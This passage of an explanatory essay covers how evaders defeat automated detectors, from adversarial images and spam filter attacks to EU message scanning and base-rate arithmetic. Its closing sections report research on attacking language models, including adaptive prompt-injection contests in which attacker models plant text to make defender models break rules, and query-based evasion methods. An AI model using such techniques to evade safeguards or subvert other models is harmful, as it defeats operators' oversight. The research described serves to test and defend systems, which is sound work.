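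Robustness is worth having only in a detector that also finds violations. If 95% of images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust, because no change to an image alters its answer. In the same way, if 1% of payments are fraudulent, a fraud detector that passes every payment is right 99% of the time, and no change to a payment alters its answer.

For enforcement, the condition about distance between categories matters most. A person's face hardly changes between the day before an 18th birthday and the day after, so no method of estimating age from a face can keep those two categories well apart. The overlap that Hanaoka and colleagues measured, with some 17-year-olds passing as 25, occurs even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Detecting copies of one particular banned image is probably much easier, because the copies closely resemble one another and most other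 images look nothing like them.

### How robust the best models are

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it to cut the error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Stronger attacks soon defeated that version, and later versions train against multi-step attacks.

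Researchers measure resistance to these changes as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest tested alteration within a stated limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The table gives its figures for the most robust model on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 categories. The human figure comes from a small study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which tested people only on CIFAR-10.

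| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Most robust model, altered images | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Same model, unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary model, unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| People, altered images | About 90% | – |

All the defended models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024, so someone may have built a better model since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figures for the strongest of four leading ImageNet models: 62.3% on altered images and 79.7% on unaltered ones.

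The attack succeeds on about one in five of the CIFAR-10 images that the most robust model would otherwise get right, and on a similar proportion of ImageNet images. This is a high failure rate for a security system, but it is far from showing that a skilled person can always succeed, especially as the test attacks have full access to the model. The figures also count any wrong answer as a success, while an evader usually needs a particular one.

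The gap that Mahloujifar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 has narrowed too, from about 24 percentage points for the 2018 model to under 7 for the current one. The current model gets 24.7% of images wrong under attack, while their search found a set of errors that would give 18.1% for a detector with about the same ordinary error rate. The smaller gap suggests that weak training caused much of the earlier failure.

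Further gains may require far more computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. Even reaching human level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their own model set a record of 74%, which a later model beat by little more than a percentage point.

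People also scored only about 90% because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their labels. In one, the change had made a horse hard to recognise. If a model gave such an image a new label, the test would count that as an error, although a person might choose the same label. This makes 100% the wrong target for the test. The theorem has the same problem, because it doesn't establish whether an altered input is still a violation.

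Defended models are less accurate on ordinary inputs. On unaltered images, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate. Some of that difference comes from the design of the models. When Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An operator who expects few evaders might sensibly decide that robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy. Tests without deliberate deception, such as NIST's age estimation test, also give vendors a reason to choose ordinary models, since a defended model would score worse for its lower accuracy and gain nothing for its robustness.

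More capable general-purpose models have this weakness too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about pictures. Small alterations to the pictures made both less accurate. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, so an operator can't tell which of two models is more robust from their accuracy on unaltered pictures.

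A high score within a pixel limit is also weak evidence of how a model handles inputs outside it. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust models confidently assigned different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models in the main test matched an individual's choice about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The low score is partly a result of the design, because the pictures were made to expose these models. But 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. Evaders can make changes larger than 8/255, and beyond that limit even a model trained against attacks may classify a picture very differently from a person.

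### In front of the camera

All of these experiments alter an image file after the camera has taken the picture. This is a realistic threat when someone can upload a file, but a person walking past a street camera cannot alter the file and can change only what is in front of the camera.

Very fine alterations are useless against a camera because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, many digital images record only 256 levels of brightness per pixel, and anything smaller than one level is lost. Larger alterations have to land in the right place, and the angle of the head, the distance and the light all affect which part of a face falls on which pixel. In the linear example, if a slight turn of the head puts every change on the wrong feature, the changes match the signs of the weights only by chance, and the effect drops from 10 to about 0.1. If 60% of the changes still push in the intended direction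 and 40% push the other way, the effect is 2, which is a fifth of the original but still twenty times the effect of random noise. The effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the alteration survives the camera, which a test on image files does not measure.

Physical changes have the advantage of not being limited to 8/255. Glasses, a hat or heavy make-up can change some pixels completely. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem about changes that affect only a few pixels but by any amount. For a category that fills half of the cube evenly, it guarantees that changing 300 of 10,000 pixels is enough in over 99.9% of cases. But those pixels may have to be scattered across the image, whereas glasses cover one patch. The theorem also relies on the same doubtful assumption about how the data are spread.

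A conspicuous disguise works only if nobody is looking or the people looking don't care. An officer beside a border camera, for example, can stop a traveller in a mask.

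## False alarms and the price of a stricter threshold

When evaders find ways to lower their scores, the operator can lower the threshold so that the altered cases still trigger action. But innocent cases that scored just below the old threshold will then trigger action too, so the operator will miss fewer evaders but raise more false alarms.

A stricter threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent cases, because the scores of the two groups overlap. If every violation scored above 70 and every innocent case below 60, a threshold of 65 would produce no errors. Age estimates based on faces do overlap. A website that raised its challenge age from 25 to 30 would catch more 17-year-olds, but it would also ask many more people in their late twenties for an identity document.

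### The curve that records the trade

Engineers plot this trade-off on a graph called an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that score above the threshold. The vertical axis is the detection rate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. If the threshold is so high that the system never acts, both rates are zero, and if it is so low that the system always acts, both are 100%. A detector that scored cases at random would give a straight line between those two points. As the threshold falls, a good detector finds most violations before it flags many innocent cases, so its curve climbs steeply at first.

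Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve but can't raise it. Evasion lowers the curve because evaders' violations score lower than before, while innocent cases score the same.

Suppose a detector's scores for innocent cases and for violations follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector initially catches 90% of violations and falsely flags 0.1% of innocent cases. Evaders then lower the scores of all violations by just enough to halve the detection rate to 45%.

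| False alarm rate | Detection rate before evasion | Detection rate after evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 45% |
| 1% | 98% | 74% |
| 4.6% | 99.6% | 90% |

This operator has to accept 46 times as many false alarms to get back to 90%. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, so the increase differs between detectors. The next example assumes a tenfold increase.

### What share of alarms are correct

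A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds small, but the people who have to act on alarms need to know what share of them are correct. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Of all checked cases, a share b × d are violations that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f are innocent cases that raise one. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

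If 10 million checks include 100 violations, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 90 violations and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent cases. Only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

If evaders halve the detection rate, 45 of about 10,045 alarms are correct, or 0.45%. Suppose the operator then lowers the threshold until the system finds 90 violations again, at a false alarm rate of 1%. There are now about 100,090 alarms, of which about 0.09% are correct. The system detects as many violations as it did before the evasion, but it flags ten times as many innocent cases. Recovering the 45 missed violations adds 90,000 false alarms, or 2,000 for each violation.

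At the original settings, about 99.9999% of cases that raise no alarm are innocent. This figure is high mainly because violations are rare, as it is for the fraud detector that passes every payment.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (2000) brought this calculation into the debate about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems search a network's records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and forgetting how rarely the condition it tests for occurs. Axelsson's example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

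He then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. Only 2 in every 100,000 records would then belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of them could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

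The detection rate mattered much less than the false alarm rate. Cutting detection from 100% to 70%, with the false alarm rate held at 1 in 100,000, lowered the share of alarms that were correct only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson therefore called the false alarm rate the limiting factor in intrusion detection performance. Evaders mainly lower the detection rate, so they only modestly reduce the share of correct alarms unless the operator responds by accepting more false alarms.

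Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to show that most such operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. This evidence is indirect, and his figures for the installation were plausible guesses rather than measurements. But the formula works with any figures, and most alarms can be false even when the base rate isn't tiny. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both attacks and innocent traffic, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

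### When violations are common or a second check is cheap

The table shows the share of alarms that are correct at different base rates, using the three pairs of rates from the 10-million-check example.

| Base rate | 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 45% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 31% | 8% |
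| 1 in 20 | 98% | 96% | 83% |

Axelsson's argument has little force on a road where one driver in 20 is speeding, because an operator could respond to evasion with a much stricter threshold and still be right about most of the drivers it flagged.

False alarms also matter less if the operator can check them easily. A website can tolerate an age check that challenges fourteen adults for every minor, because each adult only has to show a document. A bank can ask a customer to confirm a suspicious payment before it freezes the account. An operator who scans private messages for evidence of a serious crime has neither advantage, because violations are a tiny share of messages and checking an alarm means a stranger looks at someone's private correspondence.

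### How review capacity sets the threshold

Suppose the 10 million checks are one day's traffic, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each alarm. Reviewing 10,090 alarms takes about 505 hours, which is a day's work for 63 people. After the operator lowers the threshold to recover the lost detections, reviewing the 100,090 alarms takes about 626 people.

If the operator still has only 63 reviewers, lowering the threshold won't catch more violations, because they can't review more alarms than before. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will run out of time at about the old threshold, so the effective threshold won't change and they will find the same 45 violations. Reviewers who pick alarms at random will check about a tenth of them and find about nine violations.

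An operator can therefore set its threshold according to how many alarms its staff can review. A team that can review 1,000 alarms from 10 million checks needs a false alarm rate below about 1 in 10,000. It then has to accept the detection rate at that threshold. In the bell-curve example, this is 74% before evasion and 23% after it, so a shortage of reviewers makes evasion more effective.

Review doesn't remove every false alarm either. If reviewers confirm 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, they pass on about 86 real violations and 100 innocent cases from the original 10,090 alarms, so more than half of the confirmed cases are still wrong. At the lower threshold, they pass on the same 86 violations and about 1,000 innocent cases. This assumes that reviewers stay equally careful after looking at a thousand false alarms in a row, which Axelsson's studies of plant operators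 give some reason to doubt.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so providers need an exemption before they can scan them for child sexual abuse material. An earlier exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The EU finished adopting its replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported that the new regulation allows scanning until 2028.

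The regulation permits scanning but does not require it. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. The exemption does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

Providers can look for known abuse images or try to recognise new ones. To find known images, software reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. The fingerprint is designed to change little if someone resizes or re-saves the picture. To find new images, a provider uses a classifier trained on illegal and innocent pictures. Other classifiers scan text for signs that an adult is soliciting a child.

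Matching can't find an image that isn't on the list, but it should raise far fewer false alarms than a classifier. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) shows two chance matches, each a pair of different pictures with identical fingerprints, from a collection of 14 million. A collection that size contains about 98 trillion pairs, so even a few dozen chance matches would be a very low rate per comparison. The rate per message is higher, because a provider compares each picture with a long list.

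Under the regulation, a person must confirm new material or suspected solicitation before the provider reports it to the police or a child protection organisation. The regulation does not explicitly require this for matches with known images, although providers must ensure human oversight of the whole process.

### What is known about error rates

The regulation requires providers to keep errors as low as possible, but it sets no maximum error rate and gives no figures for the technologies in use. Providers must publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" for each technology. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the regulation took effect.

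Those reports may be hard to interpret because the regulation does not define the false positive ratio. In the example of 10 million checks, a provider could truthfully report 0.1%, the share of innocent cases that raised an alarm, or 99.1%, the share of alarms that were wrong. The European Commission, which has to design the reporting form, could settle this by asking for both. The reports also don't have to include misses, which a provider would struggle to count anyway.

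More than 600 scientists from 34 countries wrote to the EU's negotiators in early December 2026 that they judged current methods not reliable enough to detect known images, new images or solicitation. Grouping the three together may overstate how often matching known images causes accidental false alarms, though matching is much weaker against someone who alters an image on purpose.

### Objections and replies

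Abelson and colleagues, fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, wrote about client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks messages before encryption. Several of their objections also apply to scanning on a company's servers. They point out that with billions of messages a day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave millions for people to assess. Ten billion messages a day would produce 10 million false alarms. At one a minute, about 21,000 people would have to work full days to review them, while Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for all kinds of content at the time. The 1 in 1,000 rate is illustrative rather than measured, and is probably far too high for matching known images. It is a more reasonable concern for classifiers, especially those that read text. Abelson and colleagues describe a Europol list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs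 and guns, and expect that scanning everyone's phone for these words would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Their objection about evasion also depends on how many images people can review. They cite experiments in which Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye defeated matching for 99.9% of the images they tested by making nearly imperceptible changes. A provider could catch the altered copies by accepting looser matches, but it would then flag orders of magnitude more images, too many for people to review. Opponents can also use up reviewers' time by spreading harmless images that raise false alarms. Outsiders produced such images within 48 hours of the publication of the code for NeuralHash, Apple's matching system.

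These results show what skilled people can do but don't measure how many offenders do it. Abelson and colleagues write that Facebook reported over 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020. Some may have been duplicates or mistakes, and the group complains that nobody publishes proper statistics on their outcomes. Still, the number suggests that a lot of material circulates without effective disguise.

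Supporters of scanning mostly point to the benefits of correct alarms. The Council, which represents the member states, holds that voluntary scanning helps identify offenders, rescue victims and stop images from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine de Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern in March about the end of the earlier exemption. The centre-right EPP Group called the months without an exemption an "unprecedented online blind spot" in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*.

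When 0.9% of flags are correct, reviewers look at about 111 innocent cases for every real one. Many people would accept that to find an abused child, so the base-rate calculation doesn't refute the case for scanning. But they could reasonably accept 111 and reject 1,111, the figure after the stricter threshold, which means the case depends on error rates as well as on the harm scanning prevents. Human confirmation keeps many false alarms from reaching the police, but it also means more people read innocent messages.

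### The dispute over targeted scanning

The EU is also negotiating a permanent law. The Commission's original 2022 proposal would have let authorities order providers to scan, including on encrypted services. Denmark, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed dropping these orders in October 2025, partly because of doubts about the technology's reliability, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Reuters' *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025) reported that the member states agreed a position without them a month later.

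The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants mandatory scanning, but only of suspects and only with a judge's approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes the deadlock. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings this half-year, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning, in which case the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* would apply in full. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026, but early that month an agreement still looked uncertain.

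Scanning only suspects' messages raises the base rate of violations but lowers coverage. Suppose that suspects send 1,000 of the 10 million messages, including 50 of the 100 violations. At the original rates, scanning only their messages would raise 45 correct alarms and about one false one, while scanning everyone's would raise 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Reviewers could easily handle the 46 alarms, so the operator could set a much stricter threshold if the suspects tried to evade detection. But the detector would miss the 50 violations by people whom nobody suspects.

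The Council worries about those unchecked violations. It doesn't want detections to fall below the number that voluntary scanning produces now, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Parliament's approach also requires some reason to suspect a person before scanning starts. If de Bolle is right about how much investigators rely on providers' reports, some of those suspicions now come from the untargeted scanning that Parliament wants to end.

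## Evaders who learn from the system's responses

In the examples so far, evaders lowered their scores once and the operator responded once. But many evaders keep changing their methods. A spammer whose messages stop arriving rewrites them, and the filter then receives messages unlike those it learned from.

Operators usually train a detector on some past cases and test how well it classifies the rest. The result predicts future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. Past violators were not trying to evade this detector, because it didn't exist yet. Deploying it gives violators a reason to change their behavior, so the miss rate from the test may soon be out of date.

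Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to detection, such as when spammers have a new product to advertise. These changes can raise or lower scores, whereas an adaptive evader is always trying to lower them.

### What spammers could find out

In the early 2000s many people began using Bayesian spam filters, which count how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail. Each word in a new message raises or lowers the message's spam score, so a spammer can lower the score by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

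At first this didn't help spammers much. Paul Graham, the programmer who had popularised these filters in 2002, reported in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) that his own still caught over 99.7% of his spam, although spammers had started writing messages to get past it. He had argued earlier that the most useful words for spammers to add would be the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which they had no way of finding out. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004), presented at a conference at MIT that January, put the accuracy of most Bayesian filters at about 99.9%.

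At the same conference John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, another Bayesian filter, and he describes the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first attack he added random words to spam without learning which messages got through, and only 0.04% of the messages did. In the second he could see whether each message had got through, and he trained another filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

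He called the second attack impractical. A spammer who repeated it for a million people would have to send 10 billion messages. The attack also relied on remote images in the messages to report back to the sender, which users could prevent by turning off remote images.

Companies disagreed about whether adding words worked, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their products. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect, while Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, claimed that it worked. Independent tests were mixed too. In 2004 Wittel and Wu got spam past the filter SpamBayes by adding 50 common words to each message, but the same method failed against CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that such filters use.

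### A game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which an operator chooses the filter, a spammer chooses how to alter each message, and legitimate senders don't alter theirs.

In one version of the game, the operator gains 1 point for each message that the filter classifies correctly. It loses 1 for each spam message that gets through and 10 for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered and loses 1 for each word added. The model also allows for the resources needed to measure a feature, which are negligible for email but can be substantial in counter-terrorism.

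Suppose a spammer has to lower a message's spam score by 6 points to get it through a filter, and each of the best words to add lowers it by half a point. The spammer adds 12 words and still gains from having the message delivered. If the score had to fall by 12 points, the message would need 24 extra words, and delivery wouldn't be worth adding that many. The spammer would then leave the message unchanged and the filter would catch it, even though adding the 24 words would have got it through.

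The operator first trains a filter on unaltered mail, as if there were no opponent. The spammer, who knows exactly how the filter works, gets each message through with the changes that take the least effort. Because this makes the changes predictable, the operator can build a second filter that takes them into account. For each message that looks innocent, the new filter calculates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and raises its estimate of the probability that the message is spam accordingly.

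Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| First filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Second filter, spammer adds words | 93 | 0 |
| First filter, spammer swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Second filter, spammer swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

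In an ordinary test, the first filter would have caught 80% of spam, but it caught none once the spammer added words. The second filter restored the 80% rate without blocking any legitimate mail, but it recovered only part of the loss when the spammer used synonyms.

These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs, and on the spammer not expecting the operator to respond. Dalvi and colleagues accept that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. The rise from 94 misses to 481 is therefore a best case for the spammer, and the fall to 93 is close to a best case for the operator, who has predicted the spammer's method exactly.

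A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that the contest always has one if each possible alteration is either impossible for the spammer or takes the same effort as any other. To calculate it, though, the players would need to know the exact probability of every possible message.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the contest never settled. The spammer added innocent words, and the next filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, so they again appeared mainly in legitimate mail and became useful for evasion. The operator's average score alternated between two values, but in every round the filter that anticipated the spammer did better than one that didn't. The simulated spammer could only add words and always assumed that the filter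 was simple, so a more inventive spammer might have broken the cycle.

### How many queries an evader needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows everything about the filter. They asked what an evader could achieve by sending test messages, called queries, and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The evader starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then looks for a version of the blocked message that gets through with as few changes as possible.

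An evader who can add or leave out each of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, far too many to try. But in a linear filter, a word contributes the same amount to the score whatever the other words are, so the evader can learn about a few words at a time instead of testing every combination. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only as a power of the number of words, whereas the number of possible messages doubles with each extra word. If all changes are equally undesirable to the evader, they are guaranteed to find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get past the filter. For features that vary continuously, such as an amount of money, the evader can use more queries to get as close as they like to the least undesirable change that works.

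The evader needs only one message that passes the filter with little alteration, and can find it without reconstructing the filter. Reconstruction may be infeasible, since Lowd and Meek show that even working out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision may be computationally intractable.

They trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, then ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list of words. The table gives the median number of queries, with the maximum in brackets.

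| Words the evader could use | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 (6,472,000) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 (656,000) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 (755,000) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The median disguise took between 10 and 34 changes. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by over 50%. These figures exclude runs in which the search never got started, which made up 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the other filter. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by starting from different messages. They designed their method to be easy to analyse, and note that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

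A computer can easily make a few thousand queries, but that is far too many for a teenager in front of a camera. The guarantee also holds only if the evader knows which features the detector uses, can submit any combination of them, and gets consistent answers from a detector that doesn't change during the search. It covers linear detectors, and Lowd and Meek point out that the search doesn't work at all against some other simple rules. For example, if a system passes only two exact inputs, an evader who knows one can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible input.

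### Limiting what evaders can learn

An operator can interfere with these conditions by limiting how many queries each account can make. If a website allowed each account 100 queries a day, 9,000 queries would take 90 days and 261,000 would take about seven years. But an evader with 100 accounts could make 9,000 queries in a day and 261,000 in less than four weeks. The effectiveness of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can open an account.

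Delaying answers slows the evader down. If each answer took a day to arrive and the evader had to see it before choosing the next query, 9,000 queries would take almost 25 years. An evader could finish sooner by sending together any queries that don't depend on earlier answers. But many operators can't wait that long to respond. A bank that waited a day to stop a fraudulent payment might lose the money, while a platform that closes fake accounts in monthly batches loses much less by waiting.

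Hiding the score slows an evader's search but does not necessarily prevent evasion. Lowd and Meek's evader saw only the filter's decisions and still succeeded. An evader who could see a linear filter's exact scores could work out the weights of 1,000 words in 1,001 queries, one for the original message and one for each added word. With decisions alone, the median search over 1,000 words took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries and found a good disguise for the message, but not the weights.

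An operator could also hide the decision. A spam filter does this to some extent, since the sender doesn't normally see the recipient's spam folder. But if all of an email provider's customers share one filter, a spammer can open an account there and send messages to it. Lowd and Meek had this situation in mind. A filter that learns separately from each user's mail is harder to study this way, as Graham had argued.

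An age check can't hide its decision, because the visitor either gets in or doesn't. Hiding decisions also harms innocent people, who can't appeal a penalty they don't know about.

### How researchers learned to test defences

People who designed defences against adversarial examples at first made much the same mistake as an operator who tests only on past cases. They tested their defences against attacks that other researchers had already invented. From 2017 onwards, researchers who re-evaluated the defences with new attacks repeatedly overturned the published results.

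*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out a stricter standard. It defines an adaptive attack as one that a tester builds after the designers have fully specified the defence. The tester knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the agreed limits. If the designers then change the defence, the tester must attack the new version. The paper compares this to keeping test data separate from training data.

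It also recommends that testers try many attacks and count the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30% of images and a second fools it on a different 30%. A designer who tests the attacks separately can report 70% robust accuracy against each, but the model's accuracy is only 40% against an evader who can use both.

In 2019 most papers that proposed defences were still "quickly shown to be incorrect", according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues). Designers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but many weren't thorough enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences from leading conferences whose designers had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that testers have to tailor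 the attack to each defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

These failures are strong evidence against the defences as published, but a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still hold against one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive attackers of varying strength who, like most evaders of automated enforcement, could not see inside the model.

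A test should also measure how much a defence hinders legitimate users, because a system that refuses nearly everything will resist most attacks. *Gandalf the Red*, a 2025 paper, proposes judging defences on this as well as on how well they stop attackers who act in several steps. The researchers collected 279,000 attacks on language models through an online game.

### One attempt compared with fifteen

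Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's earlier responses. The defenders were language models doing office tasks such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to support tickets. The attackers, also language models, controlled one piece of text that the defender had to read and used it to try to make the defender break a rule. In one of the 21 scenarios, the rule was not to put a certain referral code in any reply. The defenders had to recognise disguised forbidden requests, although they aren't enforcement systems in the usual sense.

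Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests, five for each combination of scenario and model pair. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the replies and whether each attempt had succeeded. The defender started afresh in every round.

| Defending model | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
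| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have appeared almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped after one round. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the final column doesn't show the maximum. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in an abstract published with a 2026 machine learning conference.

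This table doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, which isn't far below the 16.8% for Gemini. Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. Every attacker got 15 attempts, but only some could see what had happened before. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender approved computer code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is large even without them.

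Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender had no record of earlier rounds and 31.5% when it could see them. An operator who can link one person's attempts may notice that they are testing the system, which gives evaders a reason to use new accounts.

These follow-up experiments covered only a few scenarios. The defenders protected invented secrets, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, so a skilled person might do better. But even the weakest defender held out for all 15 rounds in 83% of contests. In the six scenarios where no attacker succeeded by the main scoring rule, some defenders repeated protected text while refusing, so a stricter rule would count more failures.

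### Retraining and anticipation

Operators can retrain a detector on the violations that got past it. Graham-Cumming reports that Lowd and Meek, in another paper from 2005, found that retraining a spam filter stopped every type of attack they tried, even when some of the new training messages came from the attacker.

Evaders can also exploit retraining by sending messages designed to mistrain the filter. Graham-Cumming tested this in 2006 on a filter that trained on every message it received, treating its own classifications as correct. He sent it 341,700 junk messages, each containing one made-up word. Its detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, and 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages got through, or one for about every 3,400 junk messages sent. The operator could have prevented this by deleting rare words from the filter's memory or by not letting it train on its own decisions.

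Other attackers could aim to make the filter block legitimate mail. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Mason (2008) passed on a newer paper to the developers of SpamBayes in a message titled *interesting paper*. According to the paper's abstract, someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make their filter useless. But Mason remarked that the attack was very similar to the 2004 one, which he hadn't seen spammers use. An attack that works in a laboratory may take more effort than it's worth to the people who could use it.

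An operator can prepare for evaders in advance with adversarial training, which developers also use for image classifiers. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, applied it to a detector for harmful instructions hidden in documents that AI systems read. They used a language model to reword the harmful sentences, added the results to the training data, and tested the detector on attacks they had kept out of that data. Giving the reworded examples more weight in training often made the detector considerably harder to evade but moderately less useful. The best balance varied between tasks such as banking and travel.

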